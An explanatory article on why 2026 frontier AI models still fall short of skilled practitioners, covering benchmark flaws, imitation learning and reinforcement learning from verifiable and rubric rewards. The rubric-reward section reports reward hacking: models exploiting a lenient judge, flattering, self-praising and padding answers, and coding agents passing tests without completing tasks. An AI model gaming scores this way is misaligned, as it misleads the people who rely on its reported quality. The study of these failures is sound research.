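# Tasks on which frontier AI models still fall short of skilled human practitioners, and why

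## What it means for a model to be below a skilled practitioner

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. Examples in 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These models beat most people on most written tests, but they still do worse at some kinds of work than a skilled practitioner, meaning someone who does the task for a living or at a comparable standard. These shortfalls are easy to misjudge because a score depends on the test and the comparison group as well as the model.

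Developers make a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of human text, while an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring kind of output more likely. The score is the learning signal. It is called a verifiable reward when a computer can produce it automatically, by running a program's tests or matching an answer against a known one. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to the company's work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

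A model's weights stay fixed after training, so a week of work on a company's accounts doesn't change them. A new bookkeeper would know by the end of that week which supplier always sends its invoices late. This lasting improvement from experience is learning on the job. The model has a partial substitute in its context window, the text and images it can take into account at once. Software can save notes and put them back into the window later without changing the weights.

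An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a terminal, a browser or a desktop. The harness, which some papers call the "scaffold", is the software that supplies the tools, manages the context and runs the steps. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI on how it runs the well-known coding test of that name, describes a simple harness. The model has a command line and two file-editing tools. It takes one action and reads the output before taking the next, and after each turn the harness reports how many tokens are left. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a harness used for a set of unsolved mathematics problems. This harness also offers web search and lets the model compact its earlier work as the context window fills.

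### The conditions of a fair comparison

A model is below a skilled practitioner on a task if its work is worse than that of a specified group of people when both have the same tools and information and work within a stated time and budget. If any of these conditions is missing, the claim is hard to interpret. For example, if a lawyer with a case-law database outperforms a model without one, the difference may be mostly due to the database.

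Some tests measure models under well-controlled conditions but include no human comparison. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model worked without human help on a budget of $300 per problem, and had to settle each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. The problems were on the list because mathematicians had not solved them, so this low score is not evidence that the model falls short of people.

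When a test compares a model with humans, it matters a great deal who the humans are, because the same model can easily score above ordinary children and below the best experts. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes an OpenAI test from five years earlier on which children aged nine to twelve, who were ordinary test-takers, scored 60% and an early model scored 55%. Epoch AI's page *Remote Labor Index* describes a test of real freelance projects, where the standard is the work a client would expect from a commissioned professional. The test's main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's deliverable meets that standard. The problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* take a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days, so the comparison there is closer to the best expert.

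The comparison also needs to specify a standard of quality. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI output on text-based job tasks, made by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, the paper projects success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, but only for work of "minimally sufficient quality". Good practitioners mostly do better than that, so a model could reach the projected rate and still be the weaker choice.

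*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, sensibly lists what a developer should disclose about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and any differences between their test and the model's. Nothing in the list is specific to chemistry, so it would work equally well for bookkeeping or film editing.

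### Full completion and partial credit

Scoring rules can reverse a comparison even when everyone agrees about what happened. Suppose a firm gives five sets of accounts to a model and the same five to a bookkeeper, and each set has ten requirements. (The example is invented.)

| | Requirements met in each of the five sets | Partial credit | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 46 of 50 (92%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
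| Bookkeeper | 10, 10, 10, 10, 5 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The model scores slightly higher than the bookkeeper on partial credit but far lower on full completion, which counts a set of accounts only if it meets every requirement. Which score matters depends on what happens to the accounts next. If a colleague checks every file anyway and can fix a missing item in ten minutes, the partial-credit score of 92% fairly describes how useful the model is. If the accounts go straight to the tax office, full completion matters more, because four out of five of the model's sets contain a mistake.

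The gap between partial credit and full completion grows with the length of the job. If a model meets each requirement with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a job of *n* requirements with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 0.95, that gives about 60% for ten requirements and 8% for fifty, while the expected partial credit stays at 95%. The formula is only a rough guide because real mistakes are not independent (one misread instruction can spoil six requirements). Still, a model can score low on full completion of long jobs while being competent at most of the parts. One way to express this dependence on length is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

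### How a test creates a gap or hides one

A weak harness or a poor hosting provider can make a model look worse than it is. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness alone moved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which covers the same analysis, reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on a science test through some providers and below 40% through others. Causes of such differences included truncated responses and token limits lower than advertised.

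SWE-bench Verified contains errors that can make models look either better or worse than they are. The set has 500 tasks, each a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, writes a change, and passes only if the change passes all the hidden tests. By early 2026 the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI, which had put the set together in 2024, wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible for the remaining failures.

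OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently examined each task. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had faults serious enough to make success extremely difficult or impossible for people as well as models.

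In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, checking implementation details that a correct solution does not need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the request, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single fault in a function that finds modular roots, but the tests cover three faults that the original programmer fixed together. Models often fixed the described fault but not the other two.

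The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 kept failing, so it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. That is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had previously estimated. If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could honestly score above about 84%.

Scores did exceed it, and a co-creator of the original benchmark, commenting on Hacker News, put the best result at 93.9%. Some of the faulty tasks may just have been very hard, but OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly call for. The model's reasoning included, from memory, roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up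 to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID, reproduced the fix and details of the description. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced other fixes in similar detail. OpenAI showed such leaks for only some of the 500 tasks, so nobody can work out how many points a model gained from leaked answers or lost to faulty tests.

OpenAI sells some of these models, so it has an interest in blaming the tests for the models' failures. But its examples come from public code, so anyone can check them, and its finding about leaked answers casts doubt on its own models' scores.

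Auditors who start from the tasks that models fail will mostly find tests that are too strict, because models tend to pass the ones that are too lenient. OpenAI had recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the faulty tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers picked this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI's automated review did so in 4.1%. A model that passes such a test may look as good as a human programmer, even though the programmer's colleagues would have sent the same work back.

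### FrontierMath Tier 4: a gap that closed in fourteen months

Some gaps are real but later close. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. Most Tier 4 contributors are professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. Tier 4 had 50 problems when it appeared in July 2025, so each correct answer raised the score by two percentage points. The top score was then about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0% for most other leading models.

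Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives later scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. By 12 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, or 40 of 41 private problems.

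Part of that jump came from repairs to the test. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43, two of them public. Digital Applied (2026) noted that scores rose across the board after the correction, so some earlier "failures" had been correct answers that the grader rejected, or attempts at flawed questions. Epoch AI had also given models ten times as many tokens in November 2025 because they were increasingly running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

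The repairs cannot account for the whole rise, though. At launch, all models combined had solved three problems across all their attempts. Even if they were credited with all 19 faulty problems, the total would be only 22 of 50, or 44%.

Leaked answers are another worry, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others. Leakage should produce the opposite pattern, although the numbers are small and the test covers only that one model. Jay Pantone of Marquette University wrote the last problem to be solved. According to QbitAI, he said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

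Predictions about this test have tended to underestimate AI progress. The mathematician Terence Tao, who saw some of the original problems in 2024, thought the hardest might hold AI up for several years, and Epoch AI's sample page for Tier 4 suggested that some could go unsolved by AI for decades. When GPT-5 was new, Epoch published an analysis of the easier tiers titled *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on the corrected version of those tiers. "Today's models" was the important part of that title, and any claim that a gap exists likewise needs a date and a model's name.

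The gaps that remain in autumn 2026 have four main candidate explanations. Models may lack data, because practitioners rarely write down much of what they know and do. They may lack a learning signal, because no program can easily tell good work from mediocre work. Their context may be too short and they may have no lasting memory, so they cannot learn on the job as a person does. Or they may have a more basic limit that more data, better feedback and longer memory would not overcome. These explanations predict different patterns of success and failure across seven kinds of work on which models have trailed practitioners: multi-day software projects, commissioned professional projects, the operation of desktop software, novel visual puzzles, research judgment, literary writing and error checking.

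## The explanation from missing data

The simplest explanation for the remaining gaps is that models were trained on very little data showing how people do the work. Pretraining text contains an enormous amount of finished work, such as published novels, merged code and printed proofs. It contains far less process data, the traces of work in progress, such as a novelist's discarded chapters, an engineer's abandoned plan, the clicks that led an accountant to a missing invoice, and a senior colleague's spoken advice.

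Some process data is missing only because nobody kept it. Other knowledge is harder to collect because the people who have it cannot put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Most cyclists cannot explain how they keep their balance, and an experienced editor may know that a paragraph is wrong well before she can say why. Recording people probably captures more of this knowledge than interviewing them, since their actions can show skills they cannot describe.

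*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) gives a probabilistic account in which a writer has thoughts, *Z*, and produces a text, *X*. Training data usually includes only *X*. The paper describes web text as a "compressed" representation of the thinking behind it, and proposes that a model infer the missing thoughts and train on them along with the text. If this works well, it could make up part of the shortage without recording anyone. Meta has instead chosen to record its US employees, using software that captures their clicks and keystrokes as training data (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI*).

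### The argument from mathematics

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, argued for this explanation in *Creating a database of motivated proofs* in September 2025. He wrote that the trouble with AI for mathematics was less a shortage of data than "the wrong kind of data". Mathematicians usually leave the thinking that led to a proof out of the paper. "We tend not to mention all the failed guesses we made", he wrote, or how each failure shaped the next guess. They also leave out the reasoning that narrows the search before anyone guesses, such as noticing that a whole class of objects cannot have the required property.

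One of his examples is the cap-set problem, which is to find how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. Ellenberg and Gijswijt's solution uses polynomials in a way that it is hard to see how anyone would think of. They took the idea from an earlier paper by Croot, Lev and Pach, where it appears in the first lemma with almost no hint of its origin.

A model that learns from such papers picks up their style. When Gowers asked models to prove statements that were too hard for them, they often introduced a mathematical object without explaining where it came from, then argued that it worked. The argument was wrong but looked much like a correct one. On easier problems, models guessed an object, checked it and guessed again, which is how published proofs make it seem mathematics is done. He predicted that current approaches would plateau, with models able to handle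 questions that a specialist finds fairly straightforward but struggling with research.

Gowers's remedy is a database that shows where the ideas in a proof come from, with a target of about 1,000 entries in two years. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) had already called for datasets that cover the discovery of proofs as well as the results. Gowers thinks that asking mathematicians to write down how they found a proof does not work well, because people can forget within seconds where an idea came from. His group is therefore building a program that doesn't let contributors type in mathematics. They can only select expressions already on the screen, choose from short menus, and accept or reject obvious suggestions. A contributor who needs a number with some special property has to build it from what is already there, so the steps show how anyone could have thought of it.

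### What happens after the first mistake

The theory of imitation learning gives a more general reason why finished work might be poor training data. In imitation learning, a system learns to do what an expert did in the same situation. Flawless demonstrations cover only the situations that a flawless expert gets into. Suppose a model learns bookkeeping from perfect ledgers and then posts a payment twice. Every later step starts from a ledger unlike any in its training data, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too, and each new error makes the ledger even less like the training examples. Researchers use the term covariate shift for this mismatch between the situations a model meets in training and in use.

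Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Take a job of *T* steps, each of which costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). A learner trained by plain copying disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the situations that the expert meets. Then

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + *T*²ε.

The square arises because the learner makes about *T*ε mistakes over the job, and each one can spoil up to *T* steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, add that on some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of *T*, so no better guarantee for plain copying holds on every problem.

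With a 1% error rate and a 100-step job, *T*²ε is 100. At most 100 steps can go wrong, so the bound provides no guarantee for a learner that is 99% accurate. This is a worst-case bound, and constant factors matter here. The learner has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in the 100 steps. On average, about 37 steps go wrong if it never recovers from its first mistake, compared with 1 if each mistake spoils only its own step.

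Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then does the job itself. The expert marks what she would have done in each situation it reached, including the bad ones. A new learner trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. This lowers the limit on the extra cost to about *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the job if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With *u* at 1, the limit for the same 100 steps falls from 100 to 1. When a human expert taught a program to steer a car in a video game, DAgger did better than earlier methods.

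This improvement depends on three conditions. The expert must be able to fix mistakes within a few steps. If the learner deletes the only copy of the ledger, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound goes back to 100. The expert must also keep correcting the learner for roughly *uT* rounds, or about 100 in this example. Finally, ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, which may be messier than the expert's, so the comparison of 100 with 1 assumes that the learner can be 99% accurate there too.

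These conditions limit how much recordings of people at work can help. A recording of a bookkeeper's week is more useful than a perfect ledger because it shows her catching her own mistakes. But a model makes different mistakes (it might invent a supplier, for example), and she has never had to recover from those. The guarantee requires an expert to work through the model's mistakes, which costs much more than storing screen recordings.

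Later theory is also more favourable to plain copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) replaces the count of right and wrong actions with log loss, which penalises a learner more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models already train on a loss of this kind. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the paper's guarantee no longer gets worse as the job gets longer. The older theorem assumes a fixed error rate per step and describes how much damage follows, whereas this one describes how fast the error over a whole job falls as the learner sees more demonstrations. Enough complete demonstrations might therefore make corrections unnecessary, although few human practitioners are as consistent as the guarantee assumes.

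### Corrections for language models

Two recent experiments suggest that corrections do help language models, at least small ones. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a weaker model started fixing a software bug, and a stronger one took over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the weaker model failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the stronger model then found and fixed it. The researchers kept only the runs that passed the software's tests, and trained the weaker model only on the stronger model's turns.

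On SWE-bench Verified, this method beat plain imitation by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model scored 40.0% after training on 4,961 runs. Both methods used the same filter for passing runs, so the gain came from the data rather than a better learning signal. The benchmark's faulty tasks also affected both methods, so the comparison is more trustworthy than the scores.

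*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original method. The weaker and stronger models took turns at random within a job, with the stronger model acting less often as training went on. The stronger model also supplied the right action at every turn, whichever model was acting. A model with 8 billion weights scored 29.8%, which was 3.6 percentage points above the best rival method. That rival also trained on situations the weaker model had reached itself, so the margin doesn't measure the full effect of moving away from plain copying.

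In both experiments the "expert" was another model, and the learners were much weaker than frontier models. A frontier model has few, if any, stronger models to learn from, so its teacher would have to be a human practitioner, who is slower and more expensive. Neither experiment shows that learning from a human would work.

### What the explanation predicts

If missing data is the main cause of a gap, a modest set of the right recorded demonstrations, numbering in the thousands, should close it without any change to the model's architecture, context window or learning signal. Gowers is aiming for about 1,000 proofs, and Lauffer and colleagues used about 5,000 runs.

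A good test would also need a control, with the same model trained on an equal amount of finished work from the same field. If both versions improve equally, the model lacked material on the subject, not process data in particular. Fine-tuning a model on an author's published books, for example, tests the effect of more finished prose but not what the drafts would have added. The explanation would be less plausible if a model trained on plenty of good recordings still trailed practitioners, or if a gap closed without any such recordings.

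In mathematics, much of the gap seems to have closed without records of how mathematicians work. Gowers predicted a plateau when his own platform was still a basic prototype. Less than eight months later, Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, reported that the model produced "a piece of PhD-level research" in about an hour and that he contributed no real mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Outsiders cannot see everything the company trains on, and it may have paid mathematicians for such records. Still, Gowers' original prediction that models would struggle with research-level problems looks wrong.

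Gowers has since narrowed the claim. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), he calls the ten results "extraordinarily impressive" but suspects that models succeed mainly by trying many ideas, and that they are worse than people at sensing which are promising. He still partly blames the data, because models typically see "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers".

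An obvious objection is that young mathematicians read the same tidied-up proofs. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) pointed out that many people have proved major results without much formal training or a chance to watch others at work. Gowers accepts that human mathematicians learn little about research from one another's experience, and answers that "a lot of what we learn is by doing rather than emulating". This is sensible, but it weakens the explanation from missing data. If people acquire the skill through practice, a model might too, in which case it lacks the right kind of practice rather than a record of other people's. Gowers himself suggests changing the reward to penalise a model for exploring too many dead ends.

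### Whether the teachers set a ceiling

The main objection to collecting demonstrations is that a learner that copies people should end up about as good as the people it copies. That would often be enough to close the gaps discussed here, since a model that matches skilled bookkeepers, for example, no longer trails them. The ceiling is a more serious problem if the recordings come from employees who weren't selected for skill, because a model that matches average employees can still be worse than a skilled one. The theorems limit how much worse than the expert a learner can be, but they don't rule out its being better.

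Models are sometimes better than the people they learn from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes outperform every player in the data. This happens because of a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely option. To use an invented figure, suppose each player finds the best move 60% of the time and their mistakes are all different. A model that copies this mixture also finds the best move 60% of the time. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most common move, as if the players had voted, and that move is the best one.

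Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the voters share. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) says this kind of improvement requires uncorrelated errors, so a model would learn any bad habit common to a whole profession. The paper describes two other ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from. It can draw on many specialists, if each mostly produces data within their own field, and it can combine knowledge that no single expert had, if the data is varied enough and includes examples of such combinations.

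The paper also acknowledges that its framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. To find a method none of its teachers knew, a model probably needs to try things and learn from the results, as in reinforcement learning.

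## The explanation from missing learning signal

Trial and error only works if the learner finds out which attempts went well. A computer can check within seconds whether code passes its tests, but it may take a year to find out whether a business plan was any good. According to this explanation, models have become strong at work that a computer can check quickly and remain weak at work where success is vague, expensive to judge or slow to appear.

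In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve but only a moment to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

Under Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is easiest to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties. He adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing material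 in advance, such as an answer key or thorough tests.

His idea is stronger than his evidence for it. He notes that most benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also thinks hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare with. Code and mathematics also have unusually large amounts of public text, so a lack of data in other fields could explain part of the same pattern.

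In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) focus more on the source of the learning signal. They argue that when an expert rates a model's advice before anyone has acted on it, the model cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened in the world, such as a student's exam result or the strength of a new material. Their main example is AlphaProof, which proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 human proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

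### How a verifiable reward changes a model

A popular method of training on verifiable rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used it at larger scale for its reasoning model R1, according to *OR Else* (2026). The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and a program scores each one, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then works out the advantage of each attempt, which is how far its reward *r* lies above or below the group's average:

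advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far one update can go. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four of the eight succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure −1, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

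If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all eight in a group fail is (1 − *p*)⁸. The next table gives the share of groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
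|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 52.6% |

At a 1% success rate, the model needs about 13 groups of eight, or 104 attempts, to get one group that provides a learning signal. That is practical if an attempt is a page of algebra, but not if it is a week of agent work. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, which help a lot at 1% but very little at 0.1%. A later variant called DAPO, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, keeps only groups that contain at least one success and one failure. This makes better use of each update but adds no signal on problems the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that most need new ways of reasoning.

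An easy way to check answers is therefore not enough to provide a learning signal. Training directly on the Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra failed to settle would probably have produced very little of it, even though Lean can check the proofs automatically.

### One reward for a long job

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to move a company's records to a new database. It chooses the wrong date format at step 12, does everything else well, and fails the final test. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training makes all 200 steps less likely, including the 199 good ones. If another attempt succeeds despite a clumsy detour, training makes the detour more likely. With enough attempts these errors average out, because the wrong date format turns up more often in failures than in successes. But long attempts take a lot of compute, and the more steps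 there are, the more attempts it takes to tell which steps mattered.

A model's final answers can improve without its reasoning improving. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a second model, given only the first model's written reasoning, could tell which answer that reasoning supported. The paper concludes that rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that the reasoning supports the answer, or even affects it.

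One remedy is to reward each step of a solution. *DeepSeekMath* tried this with a second model that scored every step, and a token's advantage depended on the scores from that point onwards. This worked better than a single reward at the end, at least for a small model doing mathematics. But it requires training the scoring model, and judging steps is hard even for people. The paper notes that about 20% of the labels were wrong in a well-known dataset of step-by-step judgments by trained annotators.

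Models also succeed less often on longer jobs. If a job has 50 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, 53% of its groups of eight attempts contain no attempt that meets every requirement. With 100 requirements, 95% of the groups contain none. Rewarding the model for each requirement it meets would avoid this problem, provided that a program can check the requirements separately.

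### Signals for work that no program can check

Where no automatic check exists, developers often start with human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method: people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training favours the responses that the second model predicts people would like. This works for almost any kind of text, but it rewards what raters like at first reading, which may be one reason models' prose is so uniform.

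Rubrics are more specific. An expert or a model writes a list of criteria for a good answer, and a judge model awards credit for each one the answer meets. A rubric for medical advice might include naming the main side effect and saying when to see a doctor.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions, then had three frontier models from different families regrade the answers. When the training judge was weak, scores rose a lot in training, but the gains did not carry over to the other judges. The weak judge gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for points an answer only implied, and for being roughly on topic. The models exploited these weaknesses more as training went on. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the work the score is supposed to measure.

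A stronger judge reduced the problem but did not remove it. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The training had apparently made the answers worse in ways that the rubric did not cover. AI judges can be wrong, so the disagreement does not prove that the original was better, but it shows that a higher rubric score does not by itself establish that a model has improved.

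Models trained on rubrics also learn to flatter, to praise their own answers and to write at length, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to prevent gaming by checking criteria with a program where possible, and by showing the judge only the information needed for each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores attempts on a random part of the rubric at each training step, so exploiting a loophole in any one criterion raises the score less often. Both methods should make cheating harder, but they can't add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot.

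Automatic tests have the same weakness. A model trained on lenient tests like those in SWE-Bench Pro would learn that incomplete fixes are good enough. A June 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, as quoted in the blog post *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026), concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". As a coding agent improves, it also gets better at finding ways to pass the tests without completing the task.

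Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards are harder to game, because a patient's resting heart rate doesn't depend on how convincing the advice sounded. But many outcomes take too long to measure. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a small mathematics model after 460 training steps. If each step had to wait a week for results, the same training would take almost nine years.

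Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could learn to predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to plan. This would save time, but the predictions can be wrong, and the agent may learn to exploit their errors. Silver and Sutton also accept that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded mainly in simulations with clearly defined rewards, and did not extend to open-ended problems. They think that agents acting in the real world will now succeed on such problems. They may be right, but their examples of success, such as chess and formal proof, all have fast and unambiguous checks.

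### Whether the training adds ability

Even a perfect reward would be of limited use if training could only bring out abilities a model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is roughly what happens. They compared models before reinforcement learning (base models) and after it using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of scientific and mathematical problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

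In another run, the first-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Training had apparently made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but it no longer solved some that it had previously solved only occasionally. A base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right answer, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems in one set. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning.

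*DeepSeekMath* reported a similar pattern in 2024. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports another small case, in which training raised first-attempt success by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Zhang and colleagues tested which token choices explain the gain from reinforcement learning, which had raised their model's first-attempt success on a competition mathematics test from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. Making the base model favour its own likely solutions more strongly recovered almost nothing on this test. So reinforcement learning had done more than make the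 base model more confident, though the base model could write most of a solution itself with help on a few tokens.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a model can combine steps it already knows into solutions that it could not produce before. Suppose, for example, that a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly appear unable to solve it even in a test that allows 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it solves the whole problem 36% of the time. Calling this a new ability or a sharper version of an old one is mostly a choice of words.

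The model could not learn this from the 20-step problem alone, because at one success in a million it would almost never receive a reward. It would need shorter problems that use the same steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* claims that a well-chosen sequence of training problems takes a model beyond its base model's abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that whether this works depends on what the base model can already do, particularly whether it has the component skills but rarely combines them.

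This seems the most plausible reading, though the experiments have limits. Yue and colleagues tested models much smaller than frontier models and left open whether longer training would change the result. Many of these studies use Qwen models, and *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) cites a finding that even spurious rewards improve one Qwen mathematics model. Some gains on such models may therefore have little to do with what the models learned from the reward.

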